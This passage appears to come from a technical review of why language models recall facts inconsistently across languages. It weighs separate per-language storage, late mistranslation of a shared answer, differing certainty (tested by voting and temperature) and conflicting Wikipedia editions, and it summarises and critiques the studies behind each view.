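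The researchers tested each property separately. They added the same number of new facts to two training sets. In one, the new facts evened out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages. In the other, they made the differences larger, and transfer was worse. To test extractability, the researchers trained models on single characters and found that transfer was worse when one language's sentence patterns were in capitals than when everything was in lower case. Because the researchers changed the data deliberately, these results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between existing languages.

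To see how far a model has merged two languages, Blum and colleagues calculate a unification score from its internal representations just before it gives an answer:

unification score = average over facts of (similarity between languages ÷ similarity within a language)

Similarity here is the cosine between two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If two sentences stating a fact have a similarity of 0.8 when they are in the same language and 0.6 when they are in different languages, the score for that fact is 0.75. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little more difference than changing the wording.

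Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on facts learned in the other language. Part of this correlation arises because seeing more facts in both languages raised both the score and the accuracy. An untrained model also scores about 1 because it doesn't yet distinguish the languages, so the score is meaningful only once the model has learned some facts.

The experiment with two copies of English is hard to explain this way. When both copies contained the same documents, the content did not depend on the copy, yet nothing transferred. But the copy still helped the model predict the next token, because it determined which half of the vocabulary that token would come from. Blum and colleagues' models also had the advantage that names and answers were identical in both languages, which is usually not the case in English and Arabic texts.

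### Editing a fact in one language

Researchers can also test a trained model for separate stores by changing a fact in it. If a model's English and Hebrew answers about Alan Turing's birthplace come from the same store, changing the English answer should also change the Hebrew one. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tried this in 13 languages on several 7-billion-parameter models. They picked 500 facts the model knew in each language, altered its weights so that it gave a chosen false answer, and asked about the same facts in the other languages.

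Ifergan and colleagues found that Mistral, a mainly English model, gave a fact correctly in 2.8 languages on average, but an edit took effect in only 2.0, including the language in which they made it. For BLOOM, the figures were 2.6 and 1.5. The difference was greatest between languages with different scripts. When BLOOM gave a fact correctly in one language, it also did so in a language with another script 36% of the time, but only 8.4% of edits carried over between such languages. Matching answers can therefore come from separate copies of a fact.

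The researchers required names in at least 8 of the 13 languages, so a model could have learned most of these facts, such as Canada's capital, separately in each language. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that separate copies exist than that facts fail to transfer.

An edit is also an imperfect test of where a fact is stored. Ifergan and colleagues note that there may be several ways to change an answer, and that these could affect other languages differently. An edit might alter only the path from an English question to a shared fact and leave the path from Hebrew intact, making a shared fact look separate. An edit could also make separate facts look shared. "Leipzig" is spelled the same in English and French, so an edit that makes the word more likely after "Bach" might work in both languages even if the model stores the fact twice.

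Separate copies would also waste much of what a model learns. The four main models answered 42.5% of the questions correctly in at least one language but only 27.6% in their best language. Sharing all facts across languages could therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half. The paper's abstract puts the possible increase at 150%, which doesn't match these figures.

### Whether the results apply to larger models and real facts

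Invented names are unfamiliar to the model, which might make the facts unusually hard to transfer. Gaber and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiments with invented people who had common first and last names. The English–Arabic score was still only 1.3%, although the measurements were noisier.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) addresses the same objection by using real facts. The researchers continued pretraining in Persian after removing the people and things those facts were about from the Persian text, so the model could know about them only from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, which they take to mean that some of its English knowledge was available in Persian but most was not, and they call transfer "at most, limited". That is still more transfer than the invented facts would suggest, although the two scores measure different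 things and can't be compared directly.

A more serious objection is that Gaber and colleagues used equal amounts of text in two languages, whereas real models are trained on dozens of languages and mostly on English text. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found that imbalance between languages makes a large difference for copies of English. They measured each language's token efficiency, which is the amount of text a single-language model would need to predict the language equally well, divided by the amount of text in that language used to train the bilingual model. A value above 1 means that the other language helped.

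With the text split evenly between two copies, token efficiency was 0.89 for both, so a separate model for each would have done better. When one copy had 90% of the text, token efficiency for the rarer copy was 2.08, as if the model had read about twice as much of it, and the embeddings of matching words became more alike. With ten copies, token efficiency was about 1.7 even when the text was evenly divided. An even split between two languages may therefore be close to the worst case for sharing.

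The effect was much weaker for English and French. With separate tokens and a 90/10 split, token efficiency for French was only 1.05. It rose to 1.27 when the languages shared the tokens they had in common, but fell below 1 with longer training. Uneven data didn't make the model's internal representations of English and French more alike either.

Schäfer and colleagues measured text prediction, which can improve even when facts don't transfer between languages. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, adding Arabic made a model slightly better at predicting English, yet CL_eq was only 0.9%. An experiment with invented facts and mostly English text would test the objection directly.

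It is unclear whether larger models overcome the separation. Blum and colleagues found little difference when they made their models ten times larger, but even the larger models were tiny. Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Models with an ordinary vocabulary predicted text only slightly better than models in which the two languages shared no tokens. Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the separation may disappear with scale.

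The leading commercial models do better than these experiments might suggest. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score of 65% on ECLeKTic is unlikely to come mostly from facts that had also appeared in other languages, as the one about Pavagadh had. The "Ottawa" in LLaMA2's middle layers also suggests that languages share some of the steps that lead to an answer. Gaber and colleagues' results make separate storage a plausible explanation when obscure facts fail to transfer between scripts, but their largest model is too small to show how common such failures are in the leading models.

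## The view that a shared store is misread in some languages

"Ottawa" ranked highly inside LLaMA2 shortly before the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese, which separate storage does not easily explain. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the step that turns a shared answer into words of the target language. They base this view on models' internal representations during questions about mostly well-documented facts.

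### Reading and swapping internal representations

To score the tokens in its vocabulary, a model multiplies its final representation by a fixed matrix. The logit lens, the method that revealed "Ottawa", applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = U × h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the representation of the question's last token after layer ℓ, and U is the matrix. Researchers sort the tokens by score and follow the rank of a word such as "Ottawa" from layer to layer. The method takes little compute, but readings from earlier layers can be misleading because training fits the matrix only to the output of the last layer. A high rank also doesn't prove that the model uses the word to reach its answer.

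Activation patching tests what a model uses by copying a representation from its run on one prompt over the corresponding representation in its run on another. If the answer changes, the copied representation carried something that affects it. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, give the example of "The capital of France is" and "The language spoken in Germany is". At some layers, copying the last token's representation from the France prompt into the Germany prompt makes the model answer "Berlin". The representation at those layers carries the relation, "capital of", but not yet the answer. Copying it from a later layer makes the model answer "Paris".

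### One question, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues traced factual questions through the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and a small version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters. To find out what each layer contributes, they compared the last token's representation across languages for three kinds of question pair:

- the same fact, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Chinese
- the same relation with different subjects, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain
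- different relations, such as the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain

Around layer 9, pairs with different relations become less similar, so the representation has begun to reflect what the question asks for. Some layers later, pairs with different subjects also become less similar, because the representation has begun to reflect the particular answer. Pairs about the same fact stay similar, with a cosine of about 0.8 at the peak, until the last layers. Wang and colleagues divide recall into three stages on this basis:

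| Stage | LLaMA2 (32 layers) | BLOOM (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation processing | about 9 to 12 | about 9 to 15 |
| Object extraction | 12 to 28 | 15 to 19 |
| Language transition | from 28 | from 19 |

They call the representations that languages share in the middle layers a concept space. In the Canada question, LLaMA2's representation would first reflect that the answer is a capital. "Ottawa" then rises in the ranking during object extraction. During the language transition, the English word falls and Chinese words rise. When the model answers correctly, the Chinese word for Ottawa ends up ranked first, but here the Chinese word for Toronto did.

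The averages over wrong answers show a similar crossing. The right answer climbs in the middle layers, much as it does when the model answers correctly, and the wrong answer overtakes it in the last layers. When the researchers asked LLaMA2 for the capital of the Netherlands in Spanish and of West Germany in Chinese, the right English word also reached the top of the ranking each time before the model gave a wrong answer.

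However, an average and a set of examples don't show how many errors arise this way. The researchers also selected errors on questions that the model answers correctly in English, which makes the right answer more likely to appear at some point in the model's computation.

### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers cause the errors, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear function for each language that jumps from layer 30 of LLaMA2, or layer 21 of BLOOM, straight to the final representation:

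f(h) = βWh + b

They estimated W and b from questions the model had answered correctly, so the function approximates what the last layers do when the model answers correctly. The scaling factor β differs by language.

| | LLaMA2 | With shortcut | BLOOM | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 71.47 | 76.08 | 43.24 | 51.67 |
| Overlap of correct answers (%) | 70.44 | 75.52 | 54.16 | 60.32 |
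| Accuracy in English (%) | 81.41 | 85.06 | 46.81 | 58.24 |

The improvement in English is a problem for this explanation. LLaMA2's concept space already leans towards English, so an English question should need little or no language transition. Yet the shortcut raised LLaMA2's accuracy by 3.7 points in English and by an average of 4.7 in the other languages. In BLOOM, English gained 11.4 points and the others 7.9. Most of the benefit may therefore come from correcting late errors that occur in every language. The best evidence of an additional benefit is in Chinese and Japanese, where LLaMA2 gained about 7.5 points.

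The higher overlap adds little support for this view, since greater accuracy alone could raise overlap by about this much. Wang and colleagues also chose β to maximize accuracy and then tested the shortcut on all of KLAR, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

### Errors before the answer appears

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the right answer appears inside a model before it gives a wrong one. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, 477 simple questions in each of five languages other than English, such as what the main religion of Thailand is. It answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the right English answer ranked first at layer 21. The researchers conclude that in the other 78.3%, the model had failed to retrieve the answer.

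That split depends heavily on the layer. In the appendix, the right English answer ranks first at layer 26 in 957 of the 1,877 errors, or 51%. This figure is probably too high, because any token from the English answer counts as a match, even a single letter. Still, language transition could account for much more than a fifth of the errors. The count also includes any questions the model would have got wrong in English.

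Lu and colleagues also found evidence that retrieval itself is weaker outside English. Before an answer appears, the lens often shows a word for the relation, such as "religion". At layer 16, this word ranked first for 43% of English questions and 33% of questions in other languages. They also switched off the five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for each relation in English. In other languages, this badly hurt answers that had been right but had almost no effect on wrong ones. The model evidently uses some of the same heads in other languages when it answers correctly, but not when it answers incorrectly. Unlike the rankings, the attention-head result does not depend on the logit lens.

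They then tried to correct both faults with steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a representation to change what the model does:

- The translation vector is the average representation for translation requests minus the average for factual questions. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of right English readings that led to a right final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%.
- The recall vector is the average representation for questions preceded by five worked examples. The researchers added it at layer 3 to strengthen retrieval.

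Together, the vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language, but putting five worked examples in the prompt helped more. Without the translation vector, the lens often showed nonsense such as "WHAT." Some failures may therefore have come from a small model not recognizing the task, a problem the vectors would also help with.

A model may also fail because it doesn't recognize a name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters could translate the names in KLAR's facts. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

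But recognizing a name does not ensure a correct answer in both languages. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 could translate at least one name for over 99% of facts, yet it got only 64% of them right in both languages. Adding the subject's English name to the question raised its overlap of correct answers from 78% to 83%. For OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English, the gain was much larger, from 39% to 55%. Much of OLMo 2's difficulty therefore seems to arise before retrieval.

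Splitting words into many tokens may contribute to the misreading. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), links weaker performance outside English to the first few layers, which must reassemble words from their tokens before later layers can use their meaning.

### When the language enters

An answer can go wrong in translation only if the model finds it before settling on the language. Fierro and colleagues found signs of the opposite order in XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models with 7.5 and 9 billion parameters. They copied the last token's representation from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about the capital of Germany. If the model finds the answer first and adds the language later, copying at some layer should produce "París", the Spanish name for Paris. This rarely happened, and the models often answered "Berlin", in English, instead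 of the Spanish "Berlín". Where they did, the copied representation carried something like the instruction "give the capital in English", and later layers applied it to Germany.

The relation enters even earlier. When the Spanish question asked for the official language of France, copying from a middle layer often produced "París". The relation "capital of" had carried over from English, but the answer was still in Spanish.

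Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent the subject and the relation in largely the same way across languages, but extract the answer in a way specific to each language. If so, these models don't form an answer in a shared space that the last layers could then mistranslate. LLaMA2 may work differently because its training text was about 90% English. The study also examined only questions the models answered correctly, so it can't show where wrong answers begin.

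In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) replaced only the subject's name in English sentences with its equivalent in another language. They compared the model's predictions for the original and altered sentences at each layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, agreement recovered from the middle layers onwards but met a bottleneck in the last layer.

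This fits the finding that answers diverge late, but it casts doubt on translation as the reason, because the expected answer was in English in both versions. A foreign name in the input was apparently enough to disrupt the later stages of processing.

### How English the shared space is

The idea that models work in English internally comes largely from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama-2. Results differ for other models. Wang and colleagues found a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other Latin-script languages in BLOOM, while *Getting More from Less* (2024) reports no English in the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

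The lens may favour English. It can display only single tokens, and English words are more likely to be single tokens in a vocabulary built mainly from English text. A word from another language can also look English if it starts the same way as an English word. The study of Llama-2 excluded such words.

The lens can also fail to show what a model is about to answer. For comparison with their shortcut, Wang and colleagues translated the top reading at layer 30 of LLaMA2 with Google Translate, and the result was right only 13.9% of the time. Even for English questions, it was right 43% of the time, while the model's final answers were right 81% of the time. Part of this difference arises because a single token may be only the start of a name. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the English answer was not the top reading at layer 21 for 123 of the 508 correct answers, so a model doesn't seem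 to need to pass through English, at least in a form the lens can detect.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, offer a further reason for caution. They paired translations that a model did well, such as Hindi into English, with ones it did badly, such as Kashmiri into Chinese, and copied the last token's representation from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and a representation from an unrelated sentence did this just as well. The matching sentence worked better than an unrelated one only from layer 17 onward.

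The model thus favours English before this representation carries any usable content. That could explain why the lens shows an answer in English, but not why the answer is correct. Even if the lens is misleading about English, the patching results and the similarity between languages in the middle layers are still evidence that languages share much of the process.

### Newer and larger models

The versions of LLaMA2 and BLOOM that Wang and colleagues studied are old and small. Qian and Scherrer found a similar order of events in newer models. The content became available one layer after the lean towards English, and the model settled on the final language later:

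| | Lean towards English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The evidence for the last column is weaker than for the others. In Gemma 3, copying a representation switched the output between related languages such as Ukrainian and Russian only 8% of the time. Also, the tasks were translation and reading comprehension, in which the prompt supplies the content, so the results support the idea of a late language transition but don't show how these models recall facts.

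A model's size may matter more than its age. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. In the smaller models, the English answers were more probable in the middle layers. In the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, the answers in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards.

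In the smallest Gemma model, languages that relied more on their own words agreed less with the others on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.9). In the largest, the correlation was only −0.4. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve information separately in each language. But on a test of common sense the correlation was still −0.9 in the largest Gemma, so the link between separate processing and lower agreement doesn't reliably weaken with size.

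Attempts to push models towards English gave results consistent with this. Lim and colleagues found that steering models towards English mainly helped the smaller ones. Ai and colleagues copied activations from all-English sentences into mixed-language ones, which made the 1-billion-parameter Llama more consistent but not the 8-billion one. The lack of effect doesn't prove that larger models store facts separately for each language, since they may have fewer errors to correct or may not respond to such simple changes. But it makes LLaMA2 a poor guide to the leading models, which are far larger and whose internal representations outsiders generally can't examine.

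### From a shared answer to a shared fact

Even in LLaMA2, "Ottawa" in a middle layer shows only that the model can get from a Chinese question to the right answer, not that it learned the answer from English text. Facts about capitals and official languages make up more than a third of KLAR and appear often in many languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact appeared in a language's training text, the more likely the model was to recall it in that language. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. A model could also learn Canada's capital from Chinese text, yet represent it so much like the English version that the lens shows "Ottawa".

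*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for a shared store. A score calculated from a model's English representation of a fact helped predict whether the model would get that fact wrong in another language. The score was predictive in all ten languages tested with Llama-2 and in nine of ten with Qwen2.5. But obscure facts may be difficult in every language, which could produce the same result without a shared store.

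The Toronto error has another possible explanation, because "Toronto" is a common wrong answer to the question rather than a mistranslation of "Ottawa". LLaMA2 might have one memory that leads to "Ottawa" and another, formed from Chinese text, that links Canada with Toronto and overrides the first in the last layers. Fierro and colleagues' finding that answer extraction is specific to each language makes this plausible. BLOOM's "South America" for "Antarctica" looks more like a slip in wording, since the two names begin with the same token in Chinese. The crossing of ranks looks the same in either case, so it doesn't distinguish a translation error from a competing memory.

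A better test would be to plant a fact in one language during pretraining, ask for it in another and look for the answer in the middle layers. None of these studies did so. Gaber and colleagues' results suggest that for a rare fact in a different script, the middle layers often wouldn't contain the answer. The evidence for misreading is therefore strongest for widely documented facts in small and medium-sized models, and the idea remains largely untested for facts like the founding year of Kreeda Bharti.

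## The view that only the certainty differs

When asked in Hebrew for the year Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives different answers on different attempts. But the average of a hundred such answers was close to 1992, the year it gives confidently in Hindi. Piratla and colleagues (October 2025, revised 2026), who published this example, argue that most cross-lingual gaps come from this kind of uncertainty.

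### Biased and unbiased errors

An error is biased if the model's most likely answer changes with the language, and unbiased if the most likely answer stays the same but has a smaller lead in the target language. If Gemini didn't recognize the name Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew, Piratla and colleagues would expect its answers to be almost any year from 1500 BC to 2024, whereas if it recognized the name but had low confidence in the date, they would expect answers scattered around 1992. LLaMA2's "Toronto" was a biased error by this definition, because the wrong city ranked first at the end of the calculation.

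Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model gives them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the source language. In the target language the probabilities are flatter, at about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. If the model answers once in each language, the chance that the answers agree is

0.8 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.51

Now suppose the model answers many times in each language and a program keeps the most common answer. The first answer is almost always the most common in both languages, so the two languages agree. Even ten answers per language raise agreement to about 87%.

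If the leading answers differ between languages, voting instead lowers agreement. With target-language probabilities of 0.21, 0.59 and 0.21, single answers agree about a quarter of the time, but votes over many answers almost never do. Voting can therefore show which type of error is more common.

Voting also selects the most common answer when that answer is wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on hard science problems and found that majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. So even if all errors between languages were unbiased, voting would make answers consistent but not necessarily correct.

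### The mixture model

Piratla and colleagues assume that a model gives each possible answer a score, and that a higher score makes the answer more likely. The scores vary slightly between attempts because of rounding errors and, in some models, changes in which parts of the network process each token. In the source language, the scores follow a normal distribution with averages μ and variance σ². In the target language, they come from one of two distributions:

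- with probability κ, a normal distribution with averages μ ÷ τ and variance ησ²
- with probability 1 − κ, a normal distribution with averages μ_b and variance σ_b²

The first produces unbiased errors. Dividing by τ, which is at least 1 (2 in the worked example), brings the scores closer together without changing their order, and η, also at least 1, adds noise. The second produces biased errors, because a different answer has the highest average score. The goal of the study is to estimate π, the share of cases that are unbiased, which is the average of κ over all questions.

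The model also predicts that a large lead in the source language will survive in the target language. If the top two average scores are μ₀ and μ₁ and there are m possible answers, the probability of the leading answer in the source language is at least

Φ((μ₀ − μ₁) ÷ √(2(σ² + 2)))^(m−1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises towards 1 as the lead grows. In the target language, the lead is divided by τ and the variance multiplied by η, but a large enough lead still gives a probability near 1.

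Variance here means the spread of repeated answers from one trained model. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that a full statistical analysis, which would compare many models trained on the same data, would be better but is too expensive. Their tentative explanation of why variance increases is that an internal representation has a shared part and a language-specific part, and that training leaves some randomness in how the weights respond to the language-specific part. This randomness would add variance across many trained models. Within one model, however, the weights are fixed, so the language-specific part would push every Hebrew answer to a question in the same direction, which looks more like bias.

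### Estimates from averaged answers

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1 on two benchmarks: ECLeKTic, which covers local facts, and a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in five European languages. In the MMLU version, source questions are in one language, while target questions mix languages in the answer options. Because MMLU covers general knowledge, it mainly tests whether mixed languages confuse a model, not whether local facts transfer.

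The researchers asked each question ten times and compared the average answers in the source and target versions. The averages grew closer as the number of answers rose from one to ten. From these results, they estimate that about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and 95% on MMLU are unbiased.

Neither estimate is reliable. On ECLeKTic, the researchers counted the questions for which the average embeddings were closer with ten answers than with one. But averaging brings them closer even if the leading answers differ. Let D be the distance between the averages of an unlimited number of answers, and let V_s and V_t be the variances of the embeddings in the source and target languages. With n answers per language, the expected squared distance is

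D² + (V_s + V_t) ÷ n

Going from one answer to ten cuts the second term by 90% and leaves D unchanged. So a model that usually answered 1992 in Hindi and 1975 in Hebrew would tend to pass this test, as long as its answers varied.

Even a small D wouldn't prove that the model's most likely answer is the same across languages. If a model answers 1990 half the time and 1994 the other half, its average is 1992, an answer it never gives. Embeddings may also represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. The embedding of the right answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, and no more often than chance for four-digit numbers. This is a reason for caution, although judging which number is larger is harder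 than distinguishing two years, and the test did not include the embedding model that Piratla and colleagues used.

The MMLU estimate has a different fault. Its published formula measures a difference in certainty, so it can't show how often the leading answer changes. The formula subtracts the probability of the target version's top option from that of the source version's, even if these are different options. A model that always chose A in one version and B in the other, with equal probability, would have a mismatch of zero. In the worked example, where the same answer leads in both languages, the mismatch would be 0.21.

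### Evidence from the answers themselves

The better evidence comes from the 18% of ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year. With more answers per question, accuracy in the target languages rose until, for three of four models, it no longer differed significantly from accuracy in the source language. One would expect this if the right year was usually the most likely answer in both languages. However, there are only about 70 such questions, so the test could have missed a moderate gap.

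Piratla and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in the source language, using the share of its ten answers that matched the most common one rather than asking the model how sure it was. For both the year questions and MMLU, the voted answers in the two languages agreed more often as this confidence rose, and the gap nearly disappeared at the highest levels. Facts with high confidence in the source language also tended to have high confidence in the target language.

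This fits the prediction, but the same pattern could appear without transfer, because a model may learn well-known facts thoroughly in several languages. That explanation is less plausible for ECLeKTic than for MMLU. The disagreement at low confidence is harder to interpret, because when two answers are nearly tied, a sample of ten is too small to show which is more likely.

Some of the apparent bias came from mistranslated questions, which Piratla and colleagues found when they examined cases where answers still differed between languages after voting. For example, the Chinese version of a question about the Rock Basement festival used the name "Rock Cellar", and a Japanese question asked when an inscription was published instead of when it was issued.

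### Removing the randomness

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. If the same answer is most likely in both languages, setting the temperature to zero might seem an easier way than voting to make the model's answers agree.

Setting the temperature to zero worked less well for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the year questions, its accuracy in the target languages was 65% at temperature zero, compared with 70% with voting at the normal setting. The average answers in the source and target languages were also further apart, by 10.6 years instead of 8.8. Piratla and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the setting and note that some services don't use zero when a user asks for it (DeepSeek-V3 uses 0.3).

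Another likely reason is that the most probable next token doesn't always begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model answers "1992" 40% of the time, and "1985", "1986" and "1987" 20% of the time each. If it writes one digit at a time, the most likely digit after "19" is 8, with a probability of 60%. At temperature zero it would name a year in the 1980s, although 1992 is its most common answer. Temperature zero can thus introduce a bias that voting avoids.

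Removing randomness also did little to make models' choice of tools more consistent across languages. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) compared the sequences of tools that models chose for the same task in different languages. For four models, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to zero raised agreement between two runs in the same language from 0.70 to 0.84, but raised agreement between languages only from 0.60 to 0.61. Voting also raised agreement within a language more than agreement between languages. Choosing tools isn't the same as recalling facts, but these results show why an experiment on voting needs a same-language comparison.

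### Voting within one language

Diskind and colleagues test this more directly with Wikidata facts that have Wikipedia coverage in all the languages tested. When the model reasoned in the language of the question, it got 62.1% right with one attempt and 61.2% with a majority vote over 13 attempts. In Hebrew, voting lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 54.4%. When each of the 13 attempts used a different language, the vote was right 72.3% of the time.

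If the model had only been uncertain of the right answer, taking a vote over 13 attempts in the question's language should have helped. The right answer appeared at least once in those attempts for 76.1% of questions, so the model could often produce it, but another answer got more votes, which looks like biased error.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement on year questions. Those questions covered widely documented facts, whereas ECLeKTic's facts are local, and finding the majority among differently worded answers is harder than counting years. Mistakes in finding the majority may explain some of the drop in Hebrew. But the result does suggest that certainty is not the only thing that differs between languages.

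### Adding translations to the question

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce variance within a single attempt by adding translations of the question to the prompt. They left out translations in the script of the source language. If the source language was German and the question was in Hindi, for example, no translation used Latin letters, so the model did not see the German spelling of a name. The table gives the share of cases in which the model was right in both the source and the target language.

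| Score on ECLeKTic (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40.2 | 51.3 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 23.7 |
| Question translated into English | 41.9 | 54.7 | 27.9 | 50.1 | 36.2 |
| One added translation | 42.8 | 51.9 | 31.7 | 54.5 | 30.8 |
| Three added translations | 44.7 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 54.8 | 35.8 |
| Five added translations | 45.3 | 55.6 | 32.5 | 54.8 | 35.7 |

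Five translations raised the Gemini and GPT scores by 3.5 to 5.1 points and DeepSeek's by 12. On English questions from MultiLoKo, they raised scores by 1 to 5.7 points. The translations came from the benchmarks, so an ordinary user wouldn't have them.

These gains are only indirect evidence about variance, since the model still gives one answer, with no vote. A translation may help because the model understands that version of the question better. This is especially plausible for DeepSeek, which gained as much from translation into English alone as from five added translations. Between Hebrew and Indonesian, five translations lowered the scores of four of the five models.

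All the scores in the table are below 56%, mostly because the models don't know many of the facts in any language. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 51.1% of the questions correctly in their source languages, so perfect transfer would give it a score of 51.1%. Without added translations, it scored 10.9 points lower. Adding five translations closed about half of that gap, assuming they didn't also raise its accuracy in the source languages. The other half could come from variance that the method didn't remove or from biased errors.

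### Restoring the names

Piratla and colleagues restored names to their source-language form, which closed 60–70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models on ECLeKTic. The remaining difference from the source language was not statistically significant.

Goldman and colleagues got a smaller improvement from a similar hint. Without it, Gemini 2.0 Flash transferred 62.3% of the facts it answered correctly in the source language. Naming that language raised the figure to 70.0%, and giving the title of the source-language article raised it to 75.8%.

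These experiments show that the models can often use a local fact in another language once they recognize what the question is about, but they don't show that the models lacked only certainty. Piratla and colleagues explain biased error with the example of a name that a model fails to recognize. The error would be unbiased only if the model still linked the foreign spelling to the right fact, but more weakly.

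There is some evidence that knowledge can carry over between languages. Models answered correctly about Pavagadh in languages in which the name did not appear on the web, and the number of languages in which a name appeared was a poor guide to the number in which the models answered correctly. Researchers could test the effect of restoring a name's original spelling by asking the same question repeatedly with and without it, then checking whether the most common answer changes or only its margin over the other answers.

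### Weak memories and languages with little text

A weak separate memory would look much like an uncertain answer from a shared store. If a few Hebrew pages mention when Kreeda Bharti was founded, a model could learn the year weakly from them and well from Hindi text. The year 1992 would then be the most probable answer in both languages, but by a smaller margin in Hebrew, and voting would help just as much. Goldman and colleagues chose facts for which this is unlikely but still possible.

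Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem. In the smaller English–Arabic model trained by Gaber and colleagues, even 1,000 exposures in Arabic barely raised accuracy in English, which makes even an uncertain memory shared between the languages unlikely. Repeated sampling from larger models trained in the same way could show whether the invented answer becomes the most common one.

In a related experiment, Piratla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the year questions in their source languages to see whether greater certainty there would also improve answers in the target languages. The model had difficulty memorizing the facts even after 200 passes through the data, and they consider the result inconclusive.

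All 12 languages in ECLeKTic have a good deal of text online, and Piratla and colleagues warn that their analysis may not apply to languages poorly represented in the training data. With enough flattening, the distinction between biased and unbiased errors also becomes hard to test. If τ were 10 instead of 2 in the worked example, the target-language probabilities would be about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. The same answer would still be the most likely, but it would win a vote over ten answers only 45% of the time.

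## The view that each language repeats its own sources

A model may also give two answers because it learned two versions of a fact from texts that disagree. It may then be recalling both versions correctly, whereas separate storage, misreading and uncertainty are all ways of failing to recall a fact.

### How far Wikipedia's editions differ

Volunteers write each language edition of Wikipedia largely independently, and the editions differ most obviously in how much they cover. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 5.8 million articles in English, 1.1 million in Japanese and 64,000 in Bengali, so at most one English article in 90 can have its own Bengali counterpart.

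Wikipedia's language editions also contradict each other. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared nine geography articles in five languages. The Chinese edition put the death rate on K2 at 29.5% and the Italian at 26.5%. The researchers list the German edition as a third version, at 26.4%, but its figures of 80 deaths and 302 ascents give 26.5%. The English edition gave Everest's height as 8,849 metres, while another edition still had the older figure of 8,848.

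Cappa and colleagues did not measure how often such contradictions occur. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to measuring this, as it automatically checks Wikipedia summaries against the English one. The English summaries typically scored 90–100% against themselves, and those in other languages scored much lower. However, a fact lowers the score whether English Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

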